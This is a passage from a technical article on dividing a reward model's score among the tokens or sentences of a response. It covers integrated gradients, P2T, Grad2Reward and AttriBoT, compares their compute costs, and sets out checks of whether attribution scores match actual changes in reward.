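Including the neglected curvature term doesn't reliably improve the estimate. For the saturated part, it changes the estimate from 1.36 to 5.04, which is much closer to 4.53. For the steep part, it leaves the estimate at 15, because a curve has no curvature at its steepest point. That estimate is wrong because the curve bends further along the path to z = 0, which a measurement at z = 1 can't detect.

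A partial remedy is to take the gradient of the logit, the quantity inside σ. In both formulas the logit is linear in z, so the gradient gives the logit's change exactly, 6 in the saturated case and 12 in the steep one. This is worth trying with a process reward model that returns a probability. However, the scores then describe changes in log odds rather than probability, and the layers before the logit in a deep network are also nonlinear, so the gradient generally only approximates the logit's change.

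### Averaging the slope along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points. Their method, integrated gradients, draws a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and gives entry j of the input the score

(x_j − x′_j) × (the average of ∂R/∂x_j along the line).

A token's score is the sum over the entries of its embedding. For the two curves above, five evenly spaced points are nearly enough:

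| z | Slope of 5·σ(6z − 3) | Slope of 5·σ(12z − 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 5.34 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 5.34 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 10.67 |
| Average | 4.55 | 2.48 |
| Effect of removal | 4.53 | 2.50 |

With more points, the averages converge on the true drops, because integrating a slope gives the total change. For a single part, it is simpler to score the response once without that part, which gives the same result. Integrated gradients is useful when the path brings in all the parts at once, because one set of gradients then gives a score for each part.

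In the four-sentence example, all four dials are then set to t, which goes from 0 to 1. The reward for the answer grows until t = 0.5. S1 and S2 each have a slope of 2 up to that point and 0 after it, so each averages 1. S3 and S4 each have a slope of 3t, which averages 1.5. The scores of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 add up to 5, which is the difference in reward between the full response and the empty one.

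Sundararajan and colleagues call this adding-up property completeness. But the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing one sentence. S3 gets 1.5, although removing it lowers the reward by 3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one wants to treat parts that depend on one another, which a later section discusses.

Integrated gradients can follow paths other than the straight line. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that every path gives scores that add up, but other paths may lose symmetry, the rule that parts with interchangeable roles get equal credit. A path that turns on S1 fully, then S2, S3 and S4, gives 2, 0, 0 and 3. These are the prefix differences from the previous section, so scoring a response as it grows also amounts to integrating gradients along a path. Several sets of axioms single out the straight line, but according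 to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore don't show that integrated gradients is the right way to divide a reward.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that path methods require the gradient to exist and be continuous, which may not hold for networks whose functions have sharp corners. The example has such a corner in min(1, z1 + z2). The corner doesn't change the average gradient along a straight path that crosses it at one point. But a response that contains S1 without S2 is exactly on the corner. Reducing z1 there lowers the reward at a rate of 2, while increasing z1 has no effect, so the score that a single gradient gives S1 depends on the software's convention for gradients at corners.

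A further difficulty is that the points partway along the line aren't real text. The total is still correct because it depends only on the two ends of the path, but its division among the tokens depends on how the reward model behaves at the points in between. Bau Lab recommends a 2024 variant that follows a crooked path through points closer to real word embeddings, and reports better results on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

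### P2T: spreading a step's score over its tokens

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, used gradient times difference to train models on mathematical reasoning. Their method, P2T (process-to-token), starts from a process reward model whose score R_s is positive for a good reasoning step and negative for a bad one. For each token i in the step it computes

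I_i = g_i·(e_i − n),

where g_i is the gradient of the step's score and n is the embedding of the process reward model's padding token. Each token's reward is then

R_i = R_s + η·w_i·R_s, with w_i = |I_i| / (sum of |I_j| over the step).

At the default η = 0.5, every token receives the step's score, R_s, plus its share of a bonus worth half that score. Wu and colleagues keep R_s as a minimum because they expect the gradient scores to be noisy. P2T adds each token's total to the advantage that GRPO computes from the correctness of the final answer.

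The formula uses the absolute value of I_i. The table shows a good step with R_s = 0.8 and four tokens. It also includes a signed version, in which tokens with negative scores lose what they would otherwise have gained, and a softmax version, described below.

| Gradient score I_i | Reward in P2T | Signed version | Softmax version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
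| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.44 | 3.60 |

The token in the fourth row lowers the score of a good step, but P2T gives it the same bonus as a token that raises the score by the same amount. In a bad step, the bonus becomes a penalty, and a token that kept the score from falling further receives the same penalty as an equally influential token that lowered it.

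Wu and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

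These gains may come from the process reward model, which supplies information that the final answer lacks, from the way P2T spreads that information over the tokens, or both. Wu and colleagues separated the two effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Giving every token its step's score, with no gradients, raised the average from 48.0 to 50.6, and redistributing the score within each step raised it to 53.8. Attribution accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained on that model, but its share on the others is unknown.

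The 3.2-point difference is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. In a step of 100 tokens, the average bonus at η = 0.5 is half a percent of the step's score. Halving η barely lowered the average accuracy, to 53.5, and doubling it gave 53.2. A few tokens may hold most of the weight, in which case the average bonus understates the effect. Differences between training runs may also contribute, since the comparison gives only one number per setting. The quality of the process reward model matters about as much as the attribution. With two models other than the default, P2T reached 52.4 and 50.0.

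The signed version scored 52.6, which is 1.2 points below the version with absolute values. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative terms don't balance within a step, and they leave a better use of the sign to future work.

It is uncertain whether the headline result of 53.8 came from one gradient or several, or from absolute or signed scores, because the October 2026 revision followed above differs from the version in the conference proceedings. In the proceedings, Wu and colleagues used the same two numbers to compare a single-gradient estimate (52.6) with an "integrated" one (53.8). The equation they cite for the integrated estimate is GRPO's advantage formula, so the estimate's exact form is unclear. They also used a different redistribution formula, a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum. This kept the order of the signed scores, as in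 the last column of the table.

Wu and colleagues define their estimates as approximations to exact leave-one-out scores, but they don't compare the two in either version. They describe the token rewards as high-fidelity, but their evidence is that training improved. Training can improve even when the estimates are poor, since RED's gains persisted under heavy random noise.

### What to use as the null token

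P2T provides the most direct evidence on the choice of null token. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B four times with different ones:

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| Marker for the end of a turn | 50.3 |

The best and worst results differ by 3.5 points, slightly more than the whole gain from redistribution. With the end-of-turn marker, the result was no better than giving every token its step's score (50.6). Wu and colleagues explain that this marker is closely tied to the completion of a response, which is what a process reward model evaluates, so replacing a word with it adds a signal instead of removing one. The average embedding and the vector of zeros carry no such signal, but neither appears in the model's training.

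Wu and colleagues changed their argument for the padding token between versions. In the proceedings version, they reasoned that transformers usually exclude padding from attention, so the position has no effect. That reasoning doesn't apply to gradient times difference, which uses only the padding token's embedding and never runs the model with that token masked. In the revision, they make the more modest claim that Qwen-based models have seen the padding token in pretraining, where it also separates documents, but that it almost never occurs inside a reasoning response.

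Another reason to be wary of the vector of zeros is that many language models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. Shrinking an embedding to half or even a hundredth of its size then doesn't change what enters the first layer's attention. That input changes only when the vector is nearly zero, far from the original embedding, where the gradient is taken. Gradient times embedding can therefore miss much of what a token does, though it isn't simply zero, because the original embedding also reaches later layers by a route that skips this rescaling.

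The accuracies in the table show which null token worked best for training, not which gave the most faithful scores. When attributing a different reward model's score, it is worth computing gradient times difference with two or three null tokens and checking whether the same response tokens get the largest scores, with the same signs.

### Grad2Reward: the gradient of a judge's verdict

Gradients can also divide a judge's verdict among the parts of a response, if the judge's weights are available. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for open-ended questions in medicine and science, where no verifier can check the answer. Each question comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge takes the question, the response and one criterion as input, and outputs True or False. Ordinary GRPO would reward the response with the combined weight of the criteria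 it met.

For every criterion that the judge marks True, Grad2Reward takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of that verdict with respect to the embedding of each token in the response.
2. Multiply each gradient by the token's embedding to get a score b_t.
3. Convert the scores into shares with a softmax, α_t = exp(b_t/τ) / (sum of exp(b_k/τ)), where a lower τ concentrates the shares on fewer tokens.
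4. Give token t the criterion's weight times α_t.

The token's reward is the sum over all criteria, divided by the total of the positive weights. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so the tokens that contributed most to a True verdict on a fault receive the largest penalties.

Zhang and colleagues justify the scores with a Taylor expansion in all the tokens at once. To first order, the b_t add up to the log-probability of the verdict minus what that log-probability would be if every embedding were zero. A response of zero vectors is very far from the actual text, so the approximation may be poor. The total is also lost in the softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores.

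Because of saturation, Grad2Reward distinguishes less between tokens when the judge is more confident. If the judge chooses between two tokens and gives True the probability p, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. Suppose two response tokens have scores that differ by 2 when computed from the gradient of the logit. At p = 0.5 their b_t differ by 1, and with τ = 1 one token gets 2.7 times the share of the other. At p = 0.99 their b_t differ by 0.02, and the shares are almost equal.

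In training, a token's advantage also depends on its position, regardless of attribution. Grad2Reward credits each token with the sum of its own reward and those of all later tokens, then standardises these sums across all tokens of the group. If a group has two responses of equal length with rewards of 1 and 0, and the softmax spreads the 1 evenly, the sums in the good response fall from 1 at the start to almost 0 at the end, and the group mean is about 0.25. The last quarter of the good response therefore gets a negative advantage, whatever it contains.

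Grad2Reward still beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons, across three policies, four datasets and two graders. It beat RuscaRL, a method that uses the rubric to guide what the policy tries, in 20 of the 24. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and a separate, larger model graded the test answers. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one changed the scores by less than 1.5 points.

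Higher grades didn't always mean accurate text. In an example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, a user asks which drug to take against malaria. The trained model's answer first describes chloroquine as ineffective against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two main parasites it names, and later as effective against most strains of malaria.

On mathematics, Zhang and colleagues applied the same gradients to a reward model trained on whole solutions. They added the model's full score to the last token so that every token's sum would include it. Against three process reward models, this version came first or tied for first on five of six problem sets. Some margins are small. On a set of 30 competition problems, for example, the difference between 16.6% and 13.3% is one problem.

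### Does the sign matter?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the gradient contributes anything. They replaced b_t with the gradient norm, measured either as the sum of the absolute entries (L1) or as the length of the vector (L2), and left the rest of the method alone. Their table appears to show large gains for both norms over GRPO. However, its row for GRPO reads 32.2, 27.7, 41.2 and 36.2, and these are exactly the scores that their main table gives for the model before any training. In the main table, GRPO reaches 39.5, 32.7, 53.1 and 41.6. With those figures restored, the comparison looks like this:

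| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

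The norms show no clear gain over GRPO, since each is better on two datasets and worse on the other two. So the table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that token-level rewards from gradients help even when they lack direction. The table does support using gradient times embedding, which scores 2.9 points higher than GRPO on average.

This may not conflict with P2T, where the version without signs did better. P2T's absolute values still come from gradient times difference, so they reflect how far the reward would move if a particular replacement took the token's place. A gradient norm leaves out both the embedding and any replacement, so the norm variants may have done worse because they lacked that comparison rather than a sign.

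The scale of the scores may also matter, because a softmax depends on the size of the differences between them. For a gradient with 1,500 entries of similar size, the L1 norm is almost 40 times the L2 norm, so switching from L2 to L1 without changing τ can shift nearly all the reward onto a handful of tokens. The weights in P2T avoid this problem because multiplying every score by 40 leaves each token's share unchanged.

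The methods also differ in whether they preserve the total reward. Grad2Reward's softmax keeps the order of the signed scores, but its shares are all positive and add up to 1, so the response's total reward doesn't change. P2T's signed version subtracts reward from some tokens without adding it to others. In the four-token example, this lowers the step's total from 3.60 to 3.44, and the drop is larger when more of the influence is negative. A good step whose tokens have mixed influence therefore receives less reward than an equally good step whose tokens all have influence of the same sign. This could explain the 1.2-point deficit even if the signs were correct, and it fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion about imbalance.

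The signs may be less reliable than the sizes. A curved reward can slope downwards at the actual response even though removing the token would lower the reward, and gradient times difference then has the wrong sign. Absolute values would give such a token a bonus in a good step, which happens to be right. Finding out how often this occurs in real reward models requires a comparison with exact leave-one-out scores.

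## What each method costs and what access it needs

Exact leave-one-out scores take far more computation than gradient estimates when the parts are single tokens, but only a few times more when they are sentences. A forward pass is one run of the reward model from the text to the score. Leave-one-out over N parts takes N + 1 forward passes, one for the full response and one for each altered copy. Gradient times difference takes one forward and one backward pass, however many parts there are. Integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass for each point on its path.

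Some choices multiply these counts. Averaging each leave-one-out score over ten substitutes takes ten times as many altered copies, and estimating Shapley values usually takes many more passes than leave-one-out. A gradient method needs a backward pass for each number it attributes, so Grad2Reward runs one for every criterion that the judge marks True. P2T attributes a different score in each reasoning step, so it needs one backward pass per step. But if the process reward model processes tokens from left to right, a step's tokens affect that step's score only through positions inside the step, so each backward pass can cover only that step. Together, these passes take about as much computation as one backward pass over the whole response.

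### Why a backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. In a layer y = Wx, the forward pass multiplies x by W. In ordinary training, the backward pass does two multiplications of the same size, one for the gradient of x and one for the gradient of W. Gradient attribution keeps the weights frozen, so it skips the gradient of W. A backward pass to the inputs therefore takes roughly as many operations as a forward pass. The attention layers are an exception because they multiply computed quantities by each other and both need gradients, but this is a small part of the work in a text of 1,000 tokens.

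Running time may not be proportional to the number of operations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, which estimates attributions from attention weights. The paper's timings imply that a backward pass took about four times as long as a forward pass.

A backward pass also needs more memory. In a forward pass alone, software can discard most of a layer's results once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of those results again, because the slope of a nonlinear function depends on its input, so the software has to keep them for every layer. It can save memory by keeping only some and recomputing the rest, which requires at most about one more forward pass. Hu and colleagues limit memory use by computing reward-model gradients for one response at a time and releasing the stored results before they update the policy. They also run the policy, the reward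 model and the software that generates responses each on its own graphics processor.

### A worked case

Suppose a prompt has 600 tokens and the response has 20 sentences of 20 tokens each. Scoring the response once means processing 1,000 token positions, and deleting one sentence leaves 980. Sentence-level leave-one-out therefore processes 1,000 + 20 × 980 = 20,600 positions, and token-level leave-one-out processes 1,000 + 400 × 999 = 400,600.

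Much of this computation repeats earlier computation. In a reward model that reads from left to right, the internal results at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Deleting the 15th sentence doesn't change the results for the prompt or the first 14 sentences, so the model can reuse those stored results and process only the last five sentences. In a model such as RoBERTa, where the results at every position depend on the whole text, one deletion changes them all, so they can't be reused.

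Gradient methods can also reuse the prompt's results, since these don't depend on the response and the backward pass can skip them. The table counts a backward pass over one position the same as a forward pass over it.

| Method | Passes | Positions without reuse | Positions with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 20 sentences | 21 forward | 20,600 | 4,800 |
| Leave-one-out, 400 tokens | 401 forward | 400,600 | 80,800 |
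| Gradient times difference | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 points | 20 forward, 20 backward | 40,000 | 16,600 |

Scoring single tokens by removal takes 200 times as much compute as a gradient pass, or 58 times as much if both methods reuse stored results. Scoring sentences by removal takes 10 times as much, or 3.4 times with reuse. If a backward pass takes four times as long as a forward pass, the gradient method's compute rises to 5,000, or 2,600 with reuse, and the ratio for sentences falls to about 4, or 1.8 with reuse. Integrated gradients with 20 points takes more compute than exact sentence scores. With reuse, integrated gradients with 100 points takes about as much as exact scores for every token.

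Removal takes much more compute for long responses because both the number of copies and the length of each copy grow. For a response of 16,000 tokens in 800 sentences, sentence-level leave-one-out with reuse processes 6.4 million positions, about 385 times as many as scoring the response once. Dividing the same response into 20 parts of 800 tokens reduces that to about 10 times as many. A gradient pass takes about twice as much compute as scoring the response once, whatever its length.

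### AttriBoT: shortcuts for leave-one-out

Removal can also take less compute if some error is acceptable. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, tried this on the related problem of finding the passages in a document that led a language model to its answer. They attribute to the context rather than to parts of a response, and they measure the drop in the log-probability of the model's answer rather than in a reward. Their main target model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their three question-answering datasets averaged between 38 and 50 passages per question.

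AttriBoT reuses stored results and adds two approximations. The first scores paragraphs by removing them one at a time, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then removes single sentences from this shortened document. With 50 sentences in 10 paragraphs, keeping two paragraphs cuts the computation by a factor of about 4.5. The second approximation uses a smaller model from the same family to score the target model's answer.

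| Shortcut | Speed-up | Evidence that it preserves the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the unchanged prefix | 2 in theory, 1.6 measured | Same scores apart from rounding |
| Paragraphs before sentences | Approaches the number of sentences per paragraph | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| 8-billion-parameter stand-in | About 9 in theory | Correlation of 0.94 with the target model's scores |
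| 1-billion-parameter stand-in | About 70 in theory | Correlation of 0.88 with the target model's scores |

A small model can also select passages first, so that the target model scores only those. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the passages that stood out in the target model's own scores.

Together, the shortcuts made attribution over 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and 30 times faster than generating the answer. At that speed, mean average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranking the right passages come, fell by 10%. The right passages here were the ones people had marked as important. Liu and colleagues found that their shortcuts agreed better with those annotations than with the target model's own scores, so the loss of faithfulness was probably larger. In the Llama experiments, AttriBoT gave a better trade-off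 between speed and agreement with the target model than gradient norms, attention weights or the other methods they tried.

The reuse shortcut also works for rewards, and it saves more than half when a long prompt precedes the response, as the worked case shows. Removing groups first is riskier. AttriBoT keeps the highest-scoring groups because it is designed to find passages that support the answer, but a sentence can also lower a reward. If one sentence in a paragraph adds 2 points and another subtracts 2, removing the paragraph may not change the reward, and the search would then discard both sentences. Shortening the response before scoring its sentences also changes the text whose reward is being divided.

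Substituting a smaller model may work less well for reward models than for language models. Language models from the same family learn to predict much the same text, but two reward models can learn different surface cues from their preference data. For example, if the larger reward model is biased toward long responses and the smaller one isn't, the smaller one would give padding less credit than the larger one does. The high correlations reported in AttriBoT therefore need to be checked again for each pair of reward models.

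### Adding the missing terms to a gradient

A later paper, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), addresses the same problem by starting from the gradient estimate and approximating the higher-order Taylor terms that it omits. The method gives each part of the context an adjustable parameter that, at its extreme setting, hides that part from every attention head.

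To estimate the curvature for one part, the algorithm moves all the dials slightly in a random direction and measures how that part's slope changes. This change includes both the part's own curvature and its interactions with the other parts. The algorithm multiplies the change by the random number used for that part's dial and averages the results over many directions. The interactions cancel because the random numbers are independent and average zero. The same method works for higher terms. Each direction needs one backward pass for all the parts, although that pass takes more computation than an ordinary one.

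Liaw and colleagues prove that the number of passes needed for a given error doesn't grow with the number of parts, and that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. They assume stability, meaning the Taylor terms shrink quickly from one order to the next. Neither of the S-shaped reward curves in the previous section meets this condition. Their Taylor series around the actual response don't converge at the point of removal, so adding terms eventually makes the estimate worse.

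Their experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and one question with 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. They scored that passage exactly and estimated the rest. The estimated sizes of the first four Taylor terms fell, as stability requires. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say computing all 12 scores directly may be faster. For a response with hundreds of tokens, the method could be faster than direct scoring, but only if the reward model is stable.

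### What one has to have access to

Removal works with any scorer that accepts a response and returns a verdict, including a closed judge behind a paid interface or a program that checks answers. But if a judge only names a winner, deleting one sentence will often leave the verdict unchanged, so that sentence gets a score of zero. A judge that samples its text may give different verdicts on the same response, so each score may need several calls. With a closed judge, the user usually can't control whether it reuses stored results.

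Gradient methods need the scorer's weights and a score that changes smoothly with the embeddings, so they can't be used with closed judges or ordinary checking programs. They work only partly with an open judge that writes a critique before its verdict. The gradient of the verdict treats the critique as fixed text, so it misses any influence a sentence had by changing the critique. Removal methods capture that influence if the judge writes a new critique for each edited response.

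Some gradient methods also need the policy and the reward model to share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Hu and colleagues compare the chosen token with the policy's alternatives, so they must match each token's probability under the policy with its embedding in the reward model. They used a Qwen reward model for a Qwen policy and a Llama reward model for a Llama policy. Even then, the policy and reward model used different chat templates, which shifted the token positions, and tokens without a reliable match kept their ordinary GRPO weight. Hu and colleagues leave extending the method to different tokenizers, or to scorers that return only a number, to future work.

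P2T is less demanding because its null token comes from the reward model's own vocabulary. Wu and colleagues used a Qwen process reward model to train a Llama policy. When the two models' tokenizers differ, the scores have to be mapped from the reward model's tokens to the policy's. Summing the scores over each sentence largely avoids this problem, because the sentences are the same under both tokenizers.

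### Beside the cost of generating the responses

In training, attribution adds to the time spent on generation, which is usually the slowest stage. A policy writes its tokens one at a time, and *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth is the main limit on its speed, since the processor has to keep loading the model's weights and stored results. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that scoring therefore avoids the step-by-step delay that makes generation the main bottleneck, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the scoring time negligible.

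The share of training time spent generating responses varies with their length and the design of the system. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49% and 58% in its own runs and cites earlier figures from 70% to over 90%. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical training step for an 8-billion-parameter model. *History Rhymes* (2025) found shares of 84% for code and 91% for mathematics with responses of up to 16,000 tokens.

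Suppose scoring each response once takes 1% of a training step, and time is proportional to the positions processed. In the worked case, a gradient pass adds about 1% to the step, and exact sentence scores with reuse add about 4%. Exact token scores add 80% with reuse and 400% without it. Actual gradient methods have further overhead. Hu and colleagues measured 5.7% to 9.1% more processor time for their method than for GRPO.

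*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* compared the two families, although it measures each token's influence on the policy's final answer rather than on a reward model. Its timings cover only the stage that updates the policy. That stage took 1.4 times as long as in plain GRPO with a gradient estimate, and 4.2 times as long with exact tests of altered copies. Running the altered copies one at a time instead of in batches raised the factor to 18.7. If updating takes a fifth of a training step, the whole step would take 8%, 64% and 354% longer, respectively. The gradient version could need even less computation. According to *GRAIL* (2026), it has to compare the model's output with and without random noise in the embeddings, while *GRAIL*'s own method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

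Some leave-one-out scoring might be done while processors would otherwise sit idle during training. Responses differ in length, and *History Rhymes* found that the first processor to finish generating sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage. A leave-one-out score depends on only one response, so a reward model on that processor could start scoring altered copies while the others were still generating. The processor would need enough memory for both the language model and the reward model, or time to swap one for the other.

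## Testing whether the scores match the reward model

A gradient estimate takes little compute, but it is useful only if it is close to the exact leave-one-out score it approximates. The exact score itself describes only the edit that produced it. Both predict how the reward changes when the text changes, so we can test them by editing responses, scoring the edited copies with the reward model and comparing the actual changes in reward with the predicted ones.

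### The checks

1. Compare the estimates with exact scores. Choose a random sample of tokens before computing any gradients, replace each one with the null token and score the altered copies. Then calculate the Spearman correlation between exact and estimated scores, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. A high correlation means that the estimate orders the tokens as real replacement does. A low one means that the reward bends too much between the token and the null token for a straight-line estimate, or that the code has a bug.
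2. Remove the highest-scoring parts together and record how far the reward falls. Many papers call this comprehensiveness. A large drop means that the reward depended on something in those parts. A small drop means that the ranking is wrong or that the remaining parts make up for the loss.
3. Keep the highest-scoring parts and remove everything else, a test known as sufficiency. If the reward stays high, those parts are enough to earn it. If it collapses, either the method missed something the reward needs or the reward model penalises fragments.
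4. Add up the scores. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the sum should equal the reward of the response minus the reward of the baseline input. With integrated gradients, a mismatch usually means too few points along the path. A match is weak evidence, because a method that gave the whole difference to the first token would also pass.
5. Repeat the removal tests with random scores. A method passes if its choices clearly beat random sets of the same size. If they don't, its ranking is useless for predicting those edits, however large the drop was.
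6. Scramble the reward model's weights and compute the scores again. They should change completely. If they barely move, they reflect the text itself, such as the size of the embeddings, and not what the reward model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in 2018.
7. Plant a rule. Build a reward whose cause is known, such as three extra points for naming a source, and see whether the method credits the right words. A failure here is hard to explain away. A pass covers only rules of that kind.

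The comparison with random scores is important because removing randomly chosen sentences can lower the reward almost as much as removing the highest-scoring ones. In the four-sentence example, removing S3 and S4, the two sentences with the highest leave-one-out scores, lowers the reward from 6 points to 3. Removing a random pair lowers it by 2.83 points on average across the six possible pairs. The keep-only test shows a larger difference, since S3 and S4 alone receive 4 points, while an average pair receives 3.17.

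*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) tested two ways of ranking the tokens in the written reasoning of diffusion language models, which fill in a text in any order instead of from left to right. The first score measured how much hiding the answer changed the likelihood of each reasoning token. The top quarter of tokens accounted for 97.3% of the measured connection, yet resetting the tokens this score chose worked no better than resetting random sets of equal size. The second, a leave-one-out score, measured how much each reasoning token affected the answer, and its top-ranked sets beat random ones by 16.8 and 18.2 points of accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.115. A score can therefore be concentrated on a small share of tokens and still measure influence in the wrong direction, from the answer to the reasoning.

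The estimate can be compared with the exact score from removal only if both use the same null token, position and model output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their influence on a generated token, measured by its logit, log-probability or probability. The rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

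The last figure, a correlation of 0.47, is odd. By the chain rule, the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. For a single output token and a single gradient, switching between p and log p therefore multiplies every score by the same positive number, which can't change the ranking. The low correlation must come from something else, such as averaging gradients along a path or numerical error. Anyone computing single gradients for a process reward model can test the software by checking that the two rankings are identical.

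Ranks also leave out sizes and signs. If every estimate were six times too large, like the one for the steep curve earlier, the Spearman correlation would still be 1. The ordinary correlation is also worth reporting, as is the share of tokens whose estimated and exact scores have the same sign. That share should exclude tokens whose exact effect is smaller than the rounding noise.

The adding-up check has been applied to reward models, but only as an illustration. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) computes Shapley-based token scores from a reward model and gives the example response "I like apples", with a reward of 2.1 and invented rewards for its masked versions. The three tokens' scores add up to approximately the full reward, which confirms the arithmetic, but Shapley values would add up for any reward model.

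A planted rule that checks whether a particular word is present has no gradient, so to test gradient methods, either the rule must vary smoothly with the embeddings or a reward model must learn it from examples. But a network may learn to predict the examples without following the rule. In Xie's gambling experiment, even when choices depended as much as possible on past winnings, swapping in another player's winnings raised the trained networks' prediction error by at most 0.458, while it raised the true rule's error by 2.067. Yet one of those networks, the Llama model, had predicted the choices almost as well as the rule (an error of 0.392 against 0.356). Even without seeing any winnings, its error was only 0.475, compared with 1.386 for random guessing, because earlier choices carried much of the same information.

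If attribution scores showed that winnings had little influence on that Llama model, they would describe the model accurately, even though they didn't match the planted rule. Researchers should therefore use direct edits to confirm that a reward model follows a planted rule before blaming an attribution method for missing it.

### Do removal tests favor removal methods?

Exact leave-one-out scores always match the results of a test that removes one part at a time, because the method and the test perform the same operation. Gradient scores can at best tie with them. The test also shares the method's faults. If deleting a sentence lowers the reward only because the remaining text reads oddly, both the leave-one-out score and the test result include that drop. A removal test can therefore show how well gradient scores approximate the effect of removal, but not that removal gives a better account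 of the original response.

Zhao and Shan's comparison illustrates the problem. Their removal test sets random entries of each token's embedding to zero, zeroing more entries for tokens with higher scores. It then measures how much the model's prediction of the next word changes. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio of each method's result to the result for random scores, so zero means the method did no better than random.

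| Language model | Gradient times embedding | Integrated gradients | ReAGent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 0.24 | 0.32 | 2.19 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | −0.12 | 0.33 | 3.75 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 0.19 | 0.13 | 5.25 |
| GPT-2, 354 million | 1.94 | 2.41 | 3.20 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2.64 | 3.44 | 5.47 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 1.86 | 2.94 | 3.92 |

ReAGent, which replaces tokens, scores best in every row of a test that corrupts tokens. The test corrupts them differently than ReAGent does, which makes the result stronger evidence for ReAGent. But ReAGent runs until it passes a version of the keep-only test, which gives it an advantage on that test that no gradient method has.

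The choice of replacement tokens raises further doubts. Zhao and Shan used plausible tokens from RoBERTa instead of random ones because the method needed thousands of steps to finish with random tokens. But random tokens did better in the removal test on all six models. This may be because random replacement and the test both make crude edits, or because the runs with random tokens took 9 to 35 times as many steps, which would average out more noise.

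One way to answer the objection is to test the scores on combinations of parts that the method never removed together. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does this with the linear datamodeling score. The paper removes random sets of parts, predicts each result by adding the scores of the parts that remain, and computes the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual results. In the four-sentence example, 11 combinations leave out at least two sentences, and leave-one-out uses none of them.

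| Method | Scores for S1 to S4 | Correlation with single removals | Correlation over the 11 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, or a single gradient | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Prefix differences | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

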